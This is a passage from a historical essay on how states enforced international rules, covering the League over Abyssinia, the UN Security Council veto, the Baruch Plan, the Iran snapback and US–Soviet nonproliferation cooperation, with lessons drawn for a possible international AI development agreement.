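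Britain and France's wish to keep Italy as an ally best explains what happened over Abyssinia. It accounts for the concessions that France made before the invasion, the limits on sanctions that Hoare and Laval settled in advance, their plan to divide Ethiopia, and the French delay over oil. If France punished Italy, it might have to fight Germany without Italian divisions. Mussolini also had reason to think he could frighten both governments by hinting at war. The smallest group sufficient to enforce the rule was probably Britain and France with little help from others, but they expected to lose more by enforcing it than by letting Ethiopia fall.

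Britain and France hoped that limited sanctions would restrain Italy in Abyssinia without pushing it towards Germany. The sanctions angered Italy and made Mussolini more popular at home for a time, but they did not stop him, and he moved towards Germany anyway. Britain and France would probably have done better either to leave Italy alone or to press it much harder.

### Whether an oil embargo would have stopped Italy

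Mussolini gave the best-known evidence that an oil embargo would have worked. According to Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, Mussolini told Hitler at Munich in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Abyssinia within a week. His conduct during the invasion also suggests this, since he used the Hoare–Laval talks to put off an embargo and warned that he might treat one as an act of war.

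But the remark is hard to take literally. On 12 February 1936, a League committee of experts estimated that Italy's oil stocks would last three to three and a half months. This assumed that every League member joined the embargo and that the United States held its exports to their pre-1935 level. Without American cooperation, the experts thought, an embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.

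The embargo's effect would therefore have depended largely on when it began. If members had imposed it straight after the experts reported, Italy would have run out of oil in the second half of May, after the fall of Addis Ababa. If they had included oil in the sanctions from the start, on 18 November, similar stocks would have lasted until about the beginning of March. By then the Italians had beaten most of the Ethiopian armies in the north, but not the emperor's own, and were still hundreds of kilometres from the capital. Their advance relied on trucks and aircraft and would have been difficult without fuel.

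Italy could have stretched its supplies by rationing civilians and saving fuel for the army, which needed only part of what the country used. American companies could have sold it more oil, though Italy would have had to pay from gold reserves that the war and the import ban were already draining. But with only fifteen weeks of oil left, Mussolini might have sought a settlement well before it ran out.

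An early embargo with American restraint would thus have had a fair chance of stopping Italy or at least forcing it to accept much less than the whole country. A League embargo alone, or one that began in February, probably would not have worked in time. Closing the Suez Canal would have worked faster, because ships supplying the Italian army would have had to sail around Africa. An 1888 convention guaranteed free passage even in wartime, although Article 20 of the Covenant arguably overrode it between League members. The main obstacle was that Italy might have fought to reopen the canal. Britain and France would probably have won, so closing it depended on whether they were willing to accept the losses of a war.

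### Unwilling or unable

The two cases show that League members would not sacrifice much to stop a strong state that was threatening someone else. The cases are much weaker evidence that the members could not have stopped it. The members had the power to stop Italy in Abyssinia but chose not to use it. They may well have been unable to stop Japan in Manchuria, at least without the United States, but they never tried anything that would have tested this.

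The failures also do not show that a hegemon would have done better. The United States was the obvious candidate, and it had chosen to stay outside the League. Being the only possible enforcer would not have made an American government with the same priorities more eager to save Ethiopia. A dominant power could have removed the need for Britain and France to agree on timing, and the fear of facing Germany and Japan with a weakened fleet. The sceptics have a point, because that fear mattered a good deal in 1935, but it came from the number of threats at least as much as from the number of enforcers.

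The way governments handled the verdict is the more worrying precedent for an AI agreement. In 1932 five commissioners published a report that avoided saying what Japan had done, though they had no doubt about it. The 1921 resolutions had let each government decide for itself whether it had a duty to act, and an AI treaty that did the same would let its members avoid acting too. A forbidden training run would also be easier to explain away than an invasion. Even if the accused state's vote were excluded, as the Assembly did in 1933, governments friendly to it could still vote.

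Advocates of an AI ban can answer that the League's members did not believe their own survival was at stake in Manchuria or Ethiopia. The comparison is therefore much weaker if governments come to see a forbidden AI project as a threat to their own citizens.

France in 1935 is a partial counterexample. French leaders feared for their country's survival, but they saw Germany as the danger and spared Italy because they wanted its help against Germany. Similarly, a government might accept that a forbidden AI project was dangerous and still protect the state that ran it, because it needed that state's help against a rival it feared more.

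## The Security Council veto and enforcement against permanent members

Each member of the League of Nations could decide that it had no duty to punish a great power. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave that decision to a Security Council, whose orders bind every member state. But they let any of five great powers block such an order, including one against itself.

### How the Charter exempts five states

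The Council's enforcement powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order all members to cut trade, transport and communications with the offender, and it can turn to force if it considers those measures inadequate. The founders expected governments to place troops permanently at the Council's disposal. None has signed the necessary agreement, so in practice the Council can only authorise willing states to fight.

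Article 27, in *Chapter V* of the United Nations Charter, requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes for any substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members are China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. A vote against by any of them is a veto, though the Council does not treat an abstention as one. On procedural matters, such as whether to hold a meeting, any nine votes are enough.

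A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, which covers enforcement. A permanent member that invades its neighbour can therefore lawfully veto its own punishment, whereas the League's Assembly excluded Japan's vote over Manchuria. A permanent member can also veto its own expulsion and block any amendment to the Charter by refusing to ratify it.

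### Why the founders accepted the exemption

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller states attacked it that spring at the San Francisco conference, which wrote the Charter. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from two Australian delegates to Ben Chifley, their acting prime minister, describes how New Zealand asked the sponsoring powers exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain replied. Forde and Evatt reported that on 1 June the Soviet ambassador said the veto applied even to discussing a dispute. Stalin dropped this demand after an American envoy appealed to him, and the great powers agreed that none of them could stop the Council from discussing a complaint.

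The great powers would not give up the veto over enforcement, however, and few delegations asked them to. An Australian colleague of Evatt, the best-known critic, later recalled in a conference record at the National Library of New Zealand that Evatt wanted to confine the veto to enforcement under Chapter VII. Tom Connally, a senator on the American delegation, warned the smaller states that they could defeat the veto only by destroying the Charter, and tore up a copy of the draft to make his point. The relevant committee approved the voting formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

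In a joint statement on 7 June, the great powers argued that they would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace and could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of a decision they had opposed. Another reason for the veto was that the other members could not have coerced the United States or the Soviet Union without fighting a third world war. Claude, the scholar of collective security, later summed up the founders' reasoning as a preference for a deadlocked Council over a majority that starts such a war.

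The United Nations, or anything like it, would probably not have been founded without the veto. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, told senators in 1944 that the United States would not stay in the organisation for a day without a veto. The Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations. The Soviet Union had even more reason to insist on a veto, because it expected to be in the minority on most questions.

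The founders therefore deliberately designed collective security to work against every state except the five that could do the most damage. Article 51 was the other states' protection against those five, because it lets them defend themselves and one another without waiting for the Council. The members of NATO, the American-led alliance founded in 1949, relied on this article.

The veto shields permanent members from enforcement, and this bargain kept the great powers in the United Nations. No permanent member has left, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations. A similar exemption would weaken an AI agreement more. The Security Council can still do useful work on wars between smaller states, but an AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would leave out the two states most able to build what it forbids.

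### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, a year after the San Francisco conference, the American government proposed suspending the veto for atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new UN commission. The plan is the closest precedent for an international AI development monopoly.

Baruch took most of the design from a report that Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal had submitted in March. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Because inspectors would have struggled to tell a peaceful uranium plant from a military one, the report proposed that only an international authority run such plants. A government that possessed one would then be in clear violation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, and nobody would have to prove its intent.

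Baruch set out the powers of this Atomic Development Authority in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that produced dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own the output. National bodies could run safer activities, such as research reactors, which the authority would license and inspect. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge because otherwise it might not recognise a violation.

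The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated this as the main protection against a great power. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants on theirs and could start to arm too. Baruch estimated that a state might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized a working plant, and less if it had prepared in secret.

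Baruch thought that such a short breakout time called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which went much further than the report. His list of offences included possessing a bomb or separating material for one without permission, seizing the authority's property, deliberately interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. No state could use a veto to protect a violator on these matters. Baruch left the size of the penalties to the negotiators and did not say who would impose them. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so punishing the Soviet Union would have meant an American-led war.

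The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that the core of the Soviet offer was a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks.

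| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and its controls | Outlaw atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposal once the controls worked | Destruction within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Under the international authority | Under national governments |
| Punishment | International penalties without a veto | Each state's own criminal law |

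Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. On 30 December the commission nevertheless voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that followed the plan's main lines. The report needed the approval of the Security Council, where the veto applied. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first bomb.

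### Why the plan failed

Critics faulted Baruch for attacking the veto. Delegates privately called the attack "unrealistic," according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Acheson thought the promise of swift punishment added nothing to the treaty and would make Soviet acceptance almost impossible. American politicians, however, liked the attack. Connally had dramatically defended the veto in San Francisco, but a speaker at the United Nations' *Sixty-first Plenary Meeting* recalled him later asking how many people would be in jail if they could veto the sheriff or the judge.

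The clause was easy for Gromyko to object to because it conflicted with the Charter, but it probably did not decide the outcome. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors, yet the two sides remained far apart on nearly everything else. The clause would also have changed little in practice. The commission noted in its report that a grave violation might justify self-defence, for which states would not need the Council's approval. If states were unwilling to fight the Soviet Union, they could have refused to take part whether or not it had a veto.

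The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and manage its plants while the Americans kept their bombs and had a large say in when the controls were good enough. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb afterwards. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as unattractive to Washington, which would have had to destroy the only atomic arsenal in return for a promise that nobody could check.

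The Soviet Union also objected to who would control the authority. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States controlled the majority. This was broadly true in 1946. Abolishing a veto transfers power to whoever can assemble a majority, so a state that expects to lose most votes has good reason to see the change as an attack on itself.

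It is also possible that no terms would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm.

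Stalin's determination to have the bomb is probably the best single explanation, but the American terms made it impossible to be sure. Washington never offered to give up some of its bombs early, which might have shown whether he would settle for less. An AI agreement would face the same problem over who moves first. A leading state would want working inspections before it gave up its lead, and a state close behind would suspect that the inspections were meant to preserve that lead.

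### Korea and Uniting for Peace

The Security Council was able to respond to North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950 because the Soviet delegate was not there to veto its resolutions. He had boycotted the Council since January in protest at its refusal to give China's seat to the new Communist government in Beijing. On 25 June, the day of the invasion, the Council found a breach of the peace. Two days later it recommended that members help the South, and in July it asked them to place their forces under American command.

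Sixteen countries sent combat troops, but the United States supplied the great majority of them. Truman had announced American air and naval support hours before the Council recommended any. The votes made it easier for other governments to join and gave the operation a UN flag. They did not cause the American decision to fight, and the United States might well have fought without them.

After the Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, the Council could take no further important action. When Chinese troops entered the war that autumn, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling for them to leave. No great power has since left its seat empty during a major crisis.

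The United States and its supporters then looked for a method that did not depend on the Soviet Union being absent from the Council. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. It allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours if a veto prevents the Council from acting against a threat to the peace, and to recommend collective measures, including armed force where there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but these recommendations do not oblige any government to act.

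In February 1951 the UN General Assembly found that Communist China had engaged in aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods. Many Western countries applied the embargo, but the Soviet Union kept supplying China. The Korean War ended two years later with an armistice that set the dividing line close to the original border.

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 give a better comparison, because both involved invasions by permanent members. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed calls in the Council for a ceasefire, but they could not veto the procedural decision to summon the Assembly, which demanded a ceasefire on 2 November by 64 votes to 5. Britain and France stopped fighting within days, and their last troops left before the end of the year. That November, Soviet troops also crushed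 an uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union used its veto in the Council and kept its troops in Hungary after the Assembly told it to withdraw.

The procedure was almost identical for Suez and Hungary, so it cannot explain why Britain and France gave way and the Soviet Union did not. Britain was running out of dollars and needed American help to support the pound and pay for oil. The United States refused that help until Britain agreed to withdraw. The Soviet Union did not depend on the United States for anything comparable, and nobody was prepared to fight it over Hungary. Suez is the clearest case of outside pressure forcing permanent members to abandon a war, and that pressure came mainly from one much stronger state on which they depended.

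The Assembly used the procedure again after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 2 March, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw and five voted against. A smaller group led by the United States and the European Union then imposed economic sanctions. The sanctions harmed Russia considerably but did not end the war, and many of the states that had condemned the invasion kept trading with Russia.

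### Monitoring North Korea without Russia

Russia and China have sometimes voted for sanctions on a partner, including a series of UN measures against North Korea's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2017. These sanctions have no end date, so Russia cannot remove them by itself. A resolution to lift them would need nine votes, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. But the panel of experts that tracked violations needed a new mandate every year.

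In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. China abstained, according to the Croatian tportal report *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The panel closed the following month after about fourteen years. Russia had its own reason to end the panel, whose experts had been investigating Russian purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine.

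In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, created a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They did not need the Council's permission to collect and publish evidence. The team's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers North Koreans whom their government sends abroad to earn money. The Council had ordered every country to send such workers home by 2019. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 are still abroad and that they earned $450–800 million in 2025. It puts 20,000–70,000 of them in China and 15,000–30,000 in Russia, some in factories that make military drones, according to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO).

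The team has therefore filled much of the gap in detection. It gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings and published their substantive replies. However, it relies on its members' own intelligence and on public sources, and all its members are Western countries or their allies. The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, whose involvement sometimes weakened its reports but made them harder to dismiss as one-sided.

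Some governments have acted on the team's work. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union endorsed its findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear state. These governments can penalise companies and individuals, but they can't make Russia and China send the workers home.

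### The Iran snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to solve the veto problem in advance. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions in return. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them.

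According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". Unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 30 days of the notice, all the old sanctions returned automatically. A veto would block that resolution, so Russia and China could not use theirs to prevent the sanctions, but the United States, Britain or France could use theirs to make sure the sanctions returned.

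The procedure left open who counted as a participant. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members, including Britain and France, rejected its claim, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany had never withdrawn, and in August 2025 they triggered the procedure themselves. A resolution to continue the relief failed in the Council on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

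The reversal mattered because, under the ordinary rule, the nine states that opposed further relief might have supplied just enough votes to restore sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed the attempt.

Russia and China instead denied that the snapback had happened. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes the Russian delegate as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". The two governments argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to trigger the clause. They also say that all the Council's measures ended when the underlying resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Britain answered that the clause required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran had failed to comply. The legal dispute is serious, but there is no court or other body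 whose ruling both sides would accept.

The clause also protected only the sanctions, and supervising them still required Russian and Chinese consent. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council must agree on the members of its expert panel by consensus, which it never did. Diplomats said that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates in April 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. On 17 September 2026, eleven Council members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, and the panel ended without ever having met.

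Russia may also be breaking the sanctions directly. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, said that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025 (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). He presented this as a matter for independent experts to investigate, but none are in place. Waltz wants to form a monitoring panel outside the Council, similar to the one for North Korea, but gave no details of how it would work (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*).

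Neither side had changed its position by November 2026. In October, Russia and China had voted against discussing the subject, but they could not veto a procedural decision, so the Council met anyway (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The G7 group of rich democracies promised to keep applying the restored sanctions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA*, 2026). International inspectors still could not verify about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The effect of the sanctions is hard to isolate because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and were again at war with Iran in 2026. Iran, Russia and China now say that full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats end (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western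 powers demand inspections*).

### What a better voting rule could do for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could exclude the accused state from the vote, allow decisions by majority, or make penalties automatic unless a majority votes to stop them. Automatic penalties can work quickly. Under the Iran clause, sanctions returned 30 days after the complaint, while the League took 17 months to reach a finding on Manchuria. Automatic penalties also force the violator's friends to find votes, when otherwise they would only have to delay. And a lawful decision can matter to a government that is willing to act but fears the political consequences of acting alone, as in Thompson's model of sanctions.

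The drafters would have to protect the inspectors as well as the penalty. If the inspectors' mandate expires every year, or if every member must approve their appointment, a great power can stop them from working while the rule stays in force. Permanent mandates and appointment by majority vote would prevent this.

None of this would compel a great power to obey. Russia could not block the sanctions on Iran with a vote, so it treated them as void, even though it was only protecting a partner. The United States or China would have much more at stake if the accusation concerned its own AI programme. Each would also know this before signing. The Soviet Union would not join a system in which it expected the majority to be against it, and the United States had refused to join the UN without a veto. A strict voting rule might therefore keep out one of the two states the agreement most needs.

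If both did join, a majority vote against one of them would determine what the other members could lawfully do. Those members would still have to decide whether to act, and a violator that depended on them as little as the Soviet Union did in 1956 could ignore the vote.

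## How the United States and the Soviet Union jointly restrained nuclear proliferation

From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from nearly every other state, even though they were rivals and each could destroy the other. No group of states could easily coerce either of them. More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. This record is the best historical evidence that states can enforce a worldwide limit without a single hegemon.

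In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up secrecy and competed to share nuclear know-how with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Soon afterwards, they worked together to found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

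### Why restraint suited both

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) compares the superpowers to firms in a cartel. Each might have preferred its own allies to have nuclear weapons and the other's allies to go without. But if Washington had let its allies acquire them, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same. The gains would roughly have cancelled out, and both superpowers would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed their protection as much.

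The numbers here are invented to illustrate the logic. Suppose that when a superpower's own allies get the bomb, it gains 3 but loses 2 in influence over them, and that when the other side's allies get the bomb, it loses 3. In each cell, the American result comes first.

| | Moscow restrains its allies | Moscow lets its allies arm |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restrains its allies | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
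| Washington lets its allies arm | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the superpowers chose only once, each would do better by letting its allies arm, whatever the other did. But an ally needs years to build a bomb, and the other superpower can respond in that time. The realistic choice was therefore between both restraining their allies, with a payoff of 0 each, and both letting them arm, with a payoff of −2 each.

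The United States and the Soviet Union had both learned from experience that they could lose influence over allies that pursued nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959, and China then became a bitter opponent.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could restrain proliferation only because most states complied voluntarily, which left only a few to coerce. Even two superpowers would not have had the resources to coerce every country that might want the bomb. Many governments wanted it mainly in case a neighbour got it, so they had less reason to start a weapons programme if they trusted the superpowers to stop the neighbour.

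Francis Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, gives more weight to what the United States did for its own reasons. He argues that throughout the nuclear age Washington tried to slow, stop or reverse the spread of the bomb among friends as well as enemies, to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action. Its methods ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action. Policies that look unrelated can belong to this effort, as when a promise to defend an ally removes one of the ally's reasons to build its own bomb.

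If Gavin is right, the restraint of proliferation may owe more to one very strong state than to two. Nicholas Miller also concentrates on the United States, arguing in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that Washington turned against all proliferation after China's first test in 1964 because it feared that each new nuclear state would prompt others to follow. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe replies that the United States stopped most other countries even after six had the bomb, so he asks why it could not have made exceptions for a few friends. He answers that the Soviet Union would then have made exceptions too. An American committee under Roswell Gilpatric, which reviewed proliferation policy after the Chinese test, also concluded that Washington needed Soviet help.

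The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China explains the change. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities made it urgent to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany. He sees nonproliferation as partly a result of the superpowers' wider effort to avoid war. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different conditions for repeating the success. Coe and Vaynman's explanation requires two leading powers that both lose when others catch up, and Nuti's also requires that the two fear each other.

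### How each disciplined its own allies

The superpowers largely avoided free riding because each had leverage over its own allies that the other lacked. Moscow could have stopped a West German bomb only by threatening war, whereas Washington could threaten to reduce its protection of West Germany. This resembles the Zurich experiment in which players left punishment to whoever could do it most cheaply. Neither superpower could quietly neglect its share, because the other would have noticed and responded if one of its rival's allies had acquired nuclear weapons.

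Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials threatened to block finance for a nuclear power station and warned that the whole relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in the 1970s but kept some ability to pursue a weapon later. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence, the United States made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

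Such open confrontations were fairly rare. *The secret success of nonproliferation sanctions* (2014), Miller's earlier study, explains that the threat of sanctions alone deterred most governments that depended heavily on American trade or protection. Since the late 1970s, the states that pursued nuclear weapons anyway have been isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed have a poor record. Counting only those sanctions greatly understates the policy's effect.

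The Soviet Union kept tighter control from the start. After its experience with China, it stationed nuclear warheads in Eastern Europe under its own guard and required its allies to return the spent fuel from reactors it had supplied, so they could not extract plutonium. Romania complained publicly about the superpowers' treaty but signed it. Moscow also offered civilian reactors as an inducement outside the Warsaw Pact, its European alliance. It insisted that Libya ratify the treaty in 1975 and that North Korea join in 1985 before it would supply them. Daniel Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats this mixture of threats and bribes as part of how a worldwide treaty works. Each superpower bargained separately with its own clients until enough of them had joined.

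The United States did most of the visible coercion, which supports Gavin's emphasis. The Soviet Union often contributed by refusing help. This mattered more in the Middle East than in South Korea, which could hardly have asked Moscow for a bomb. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to seek Soviet nuclear weapons. Egypt did ask in the 1960s, and Moscow refused, an outcome the United States could not have achieved by pressuring its own allies.

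### Writing the treaty together

The United States and the Soviet Union took about three years to agree on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August and September 1965 each submitted a draft. The main dispute was over the multilateral force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control. Washington hoped a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany, but Moscow saw it as a way to give the Germans access to the bomb.

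By late 1966 the United States had given up the plan, and the two sides had agreed on the most important wording, which was that nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States took this to mean that it could keep its own bombs on allied territory under American guard. It explained this reading to the Soviet negotiators, who did not contest it. The agreement gave each side what it cared about most, since the Soviet Union had an assurance that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons and the United States could keep its existing arrangements in NATO.

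On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the article on inspections left blank. Several Western European countries already inspected one another's plants through their own organisation, Euratom, and did not want IAEA inspectors to replace it. A compromise in January 1968 let states make inspection agreements with the IAEA as a group. To answer complaints of unequal treatment, President Johnson had offered to open American civilian plants to inspection. The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time.

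*The Nuclear Club*, Jonathan Hunt's history of the negotiations, explains that the finished treaty counted only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joined would give up the bomb. In return, those states kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to work towards eliminating their own arsenals.

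The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and governments began to sign it on 1 July. During the negotiations, American forces were fighting North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed American ratification until the following year but did not prevent it. Two governments can evidently cooperate on one danger while they fight over much else, provided both want the result.

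West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (the Federal Republic of Germany), according to a document that Nuti takes from the historian Balazs Szalontai. The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, whereas a German one could lead to a third world war.

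### Export rules after India's test

India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The treaty had not stopped exporters from selling equipment that could also serve a weapons programme. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist, attributes this danger to competition among suppliers, since a buyer could turn to whichever country set the loosest conditions.

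In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London to coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had fifteen members by the time it published its rules in 1978. Members agreed to sell listed items only if the buyer accepted inspection of them and promised not to use them for any nuclear explosion. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

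The United States often agreed more with the Soviet Union than with its own allies about nuclear exports. France and West Germany had valuable export contracts and resisted stricter conditions, while the Soviet Union generally supported stricter conditions. The superpowers had an advantage over many commercial cartels because both cared more about security than about sales.

When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise the test, and the public American response was mild. West Germany had by then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Moscow saw India as a useful counterweight to China. Nuti concludes that both superpowers set nonproliferation aside when it conflicted with more urgent interests.

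### A Soviet warning about South Africa

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. South African workers had drilled two shafts there, each about 750 feet deep, according to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. Early that month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter asking the United States and others to make "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He sent a similar letter to the British prime minister on 8 August.

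Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and sold it nothing, so it could do little about the site it had detected. Washington had influence there but did not know exactly what the Soviet satellite had seen. In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), a draft dated 10 August, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout. Washington also told Moscow that it had raised the matter with South Africa.

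American photographs confirmed the site within days. On 13 August, officials in Washington admitted in a memorandum, since released by the National Security Archive, that they could not be sure of its purpose, but they recommended acting at once. They added that the Soviet Union and others seemed to expect the United States to take the lead. The next day, in *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), the American secretary of state told his French counterpart that their countries were South Africa's most important nuclear suppliers and had an urgent responsibility to act.

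On 23 August, less than three weeks after Brezhnev's message, Carter announced that South Africa had denied having nuclear weapons or planning to test one. The South African Embassy in the US reported to its foreign ministry that he had also called on South Africa to accept international inspection of its nuclear programme.

The Soviet Union was able to get help from the United States while still using propaganda to embarrass it. On 22 August the US Department of State told its embassy in Tokyo that Moscow was accusing the United States, other NATO members and Israel of having helped South Africa work towards a nuclear bomb.

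The pressure very probably prevented a test, but it did not end the programme. About eight months later, American intelligence analysts wrote in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were still far from certain what the South Africans were doing. In 1977 they had judged that outside pressure could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it, and Jeffrey Richelson observes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that they were right. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and had dismantled them by the time the world learned of them in 1993.

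### Why they did not stop China together

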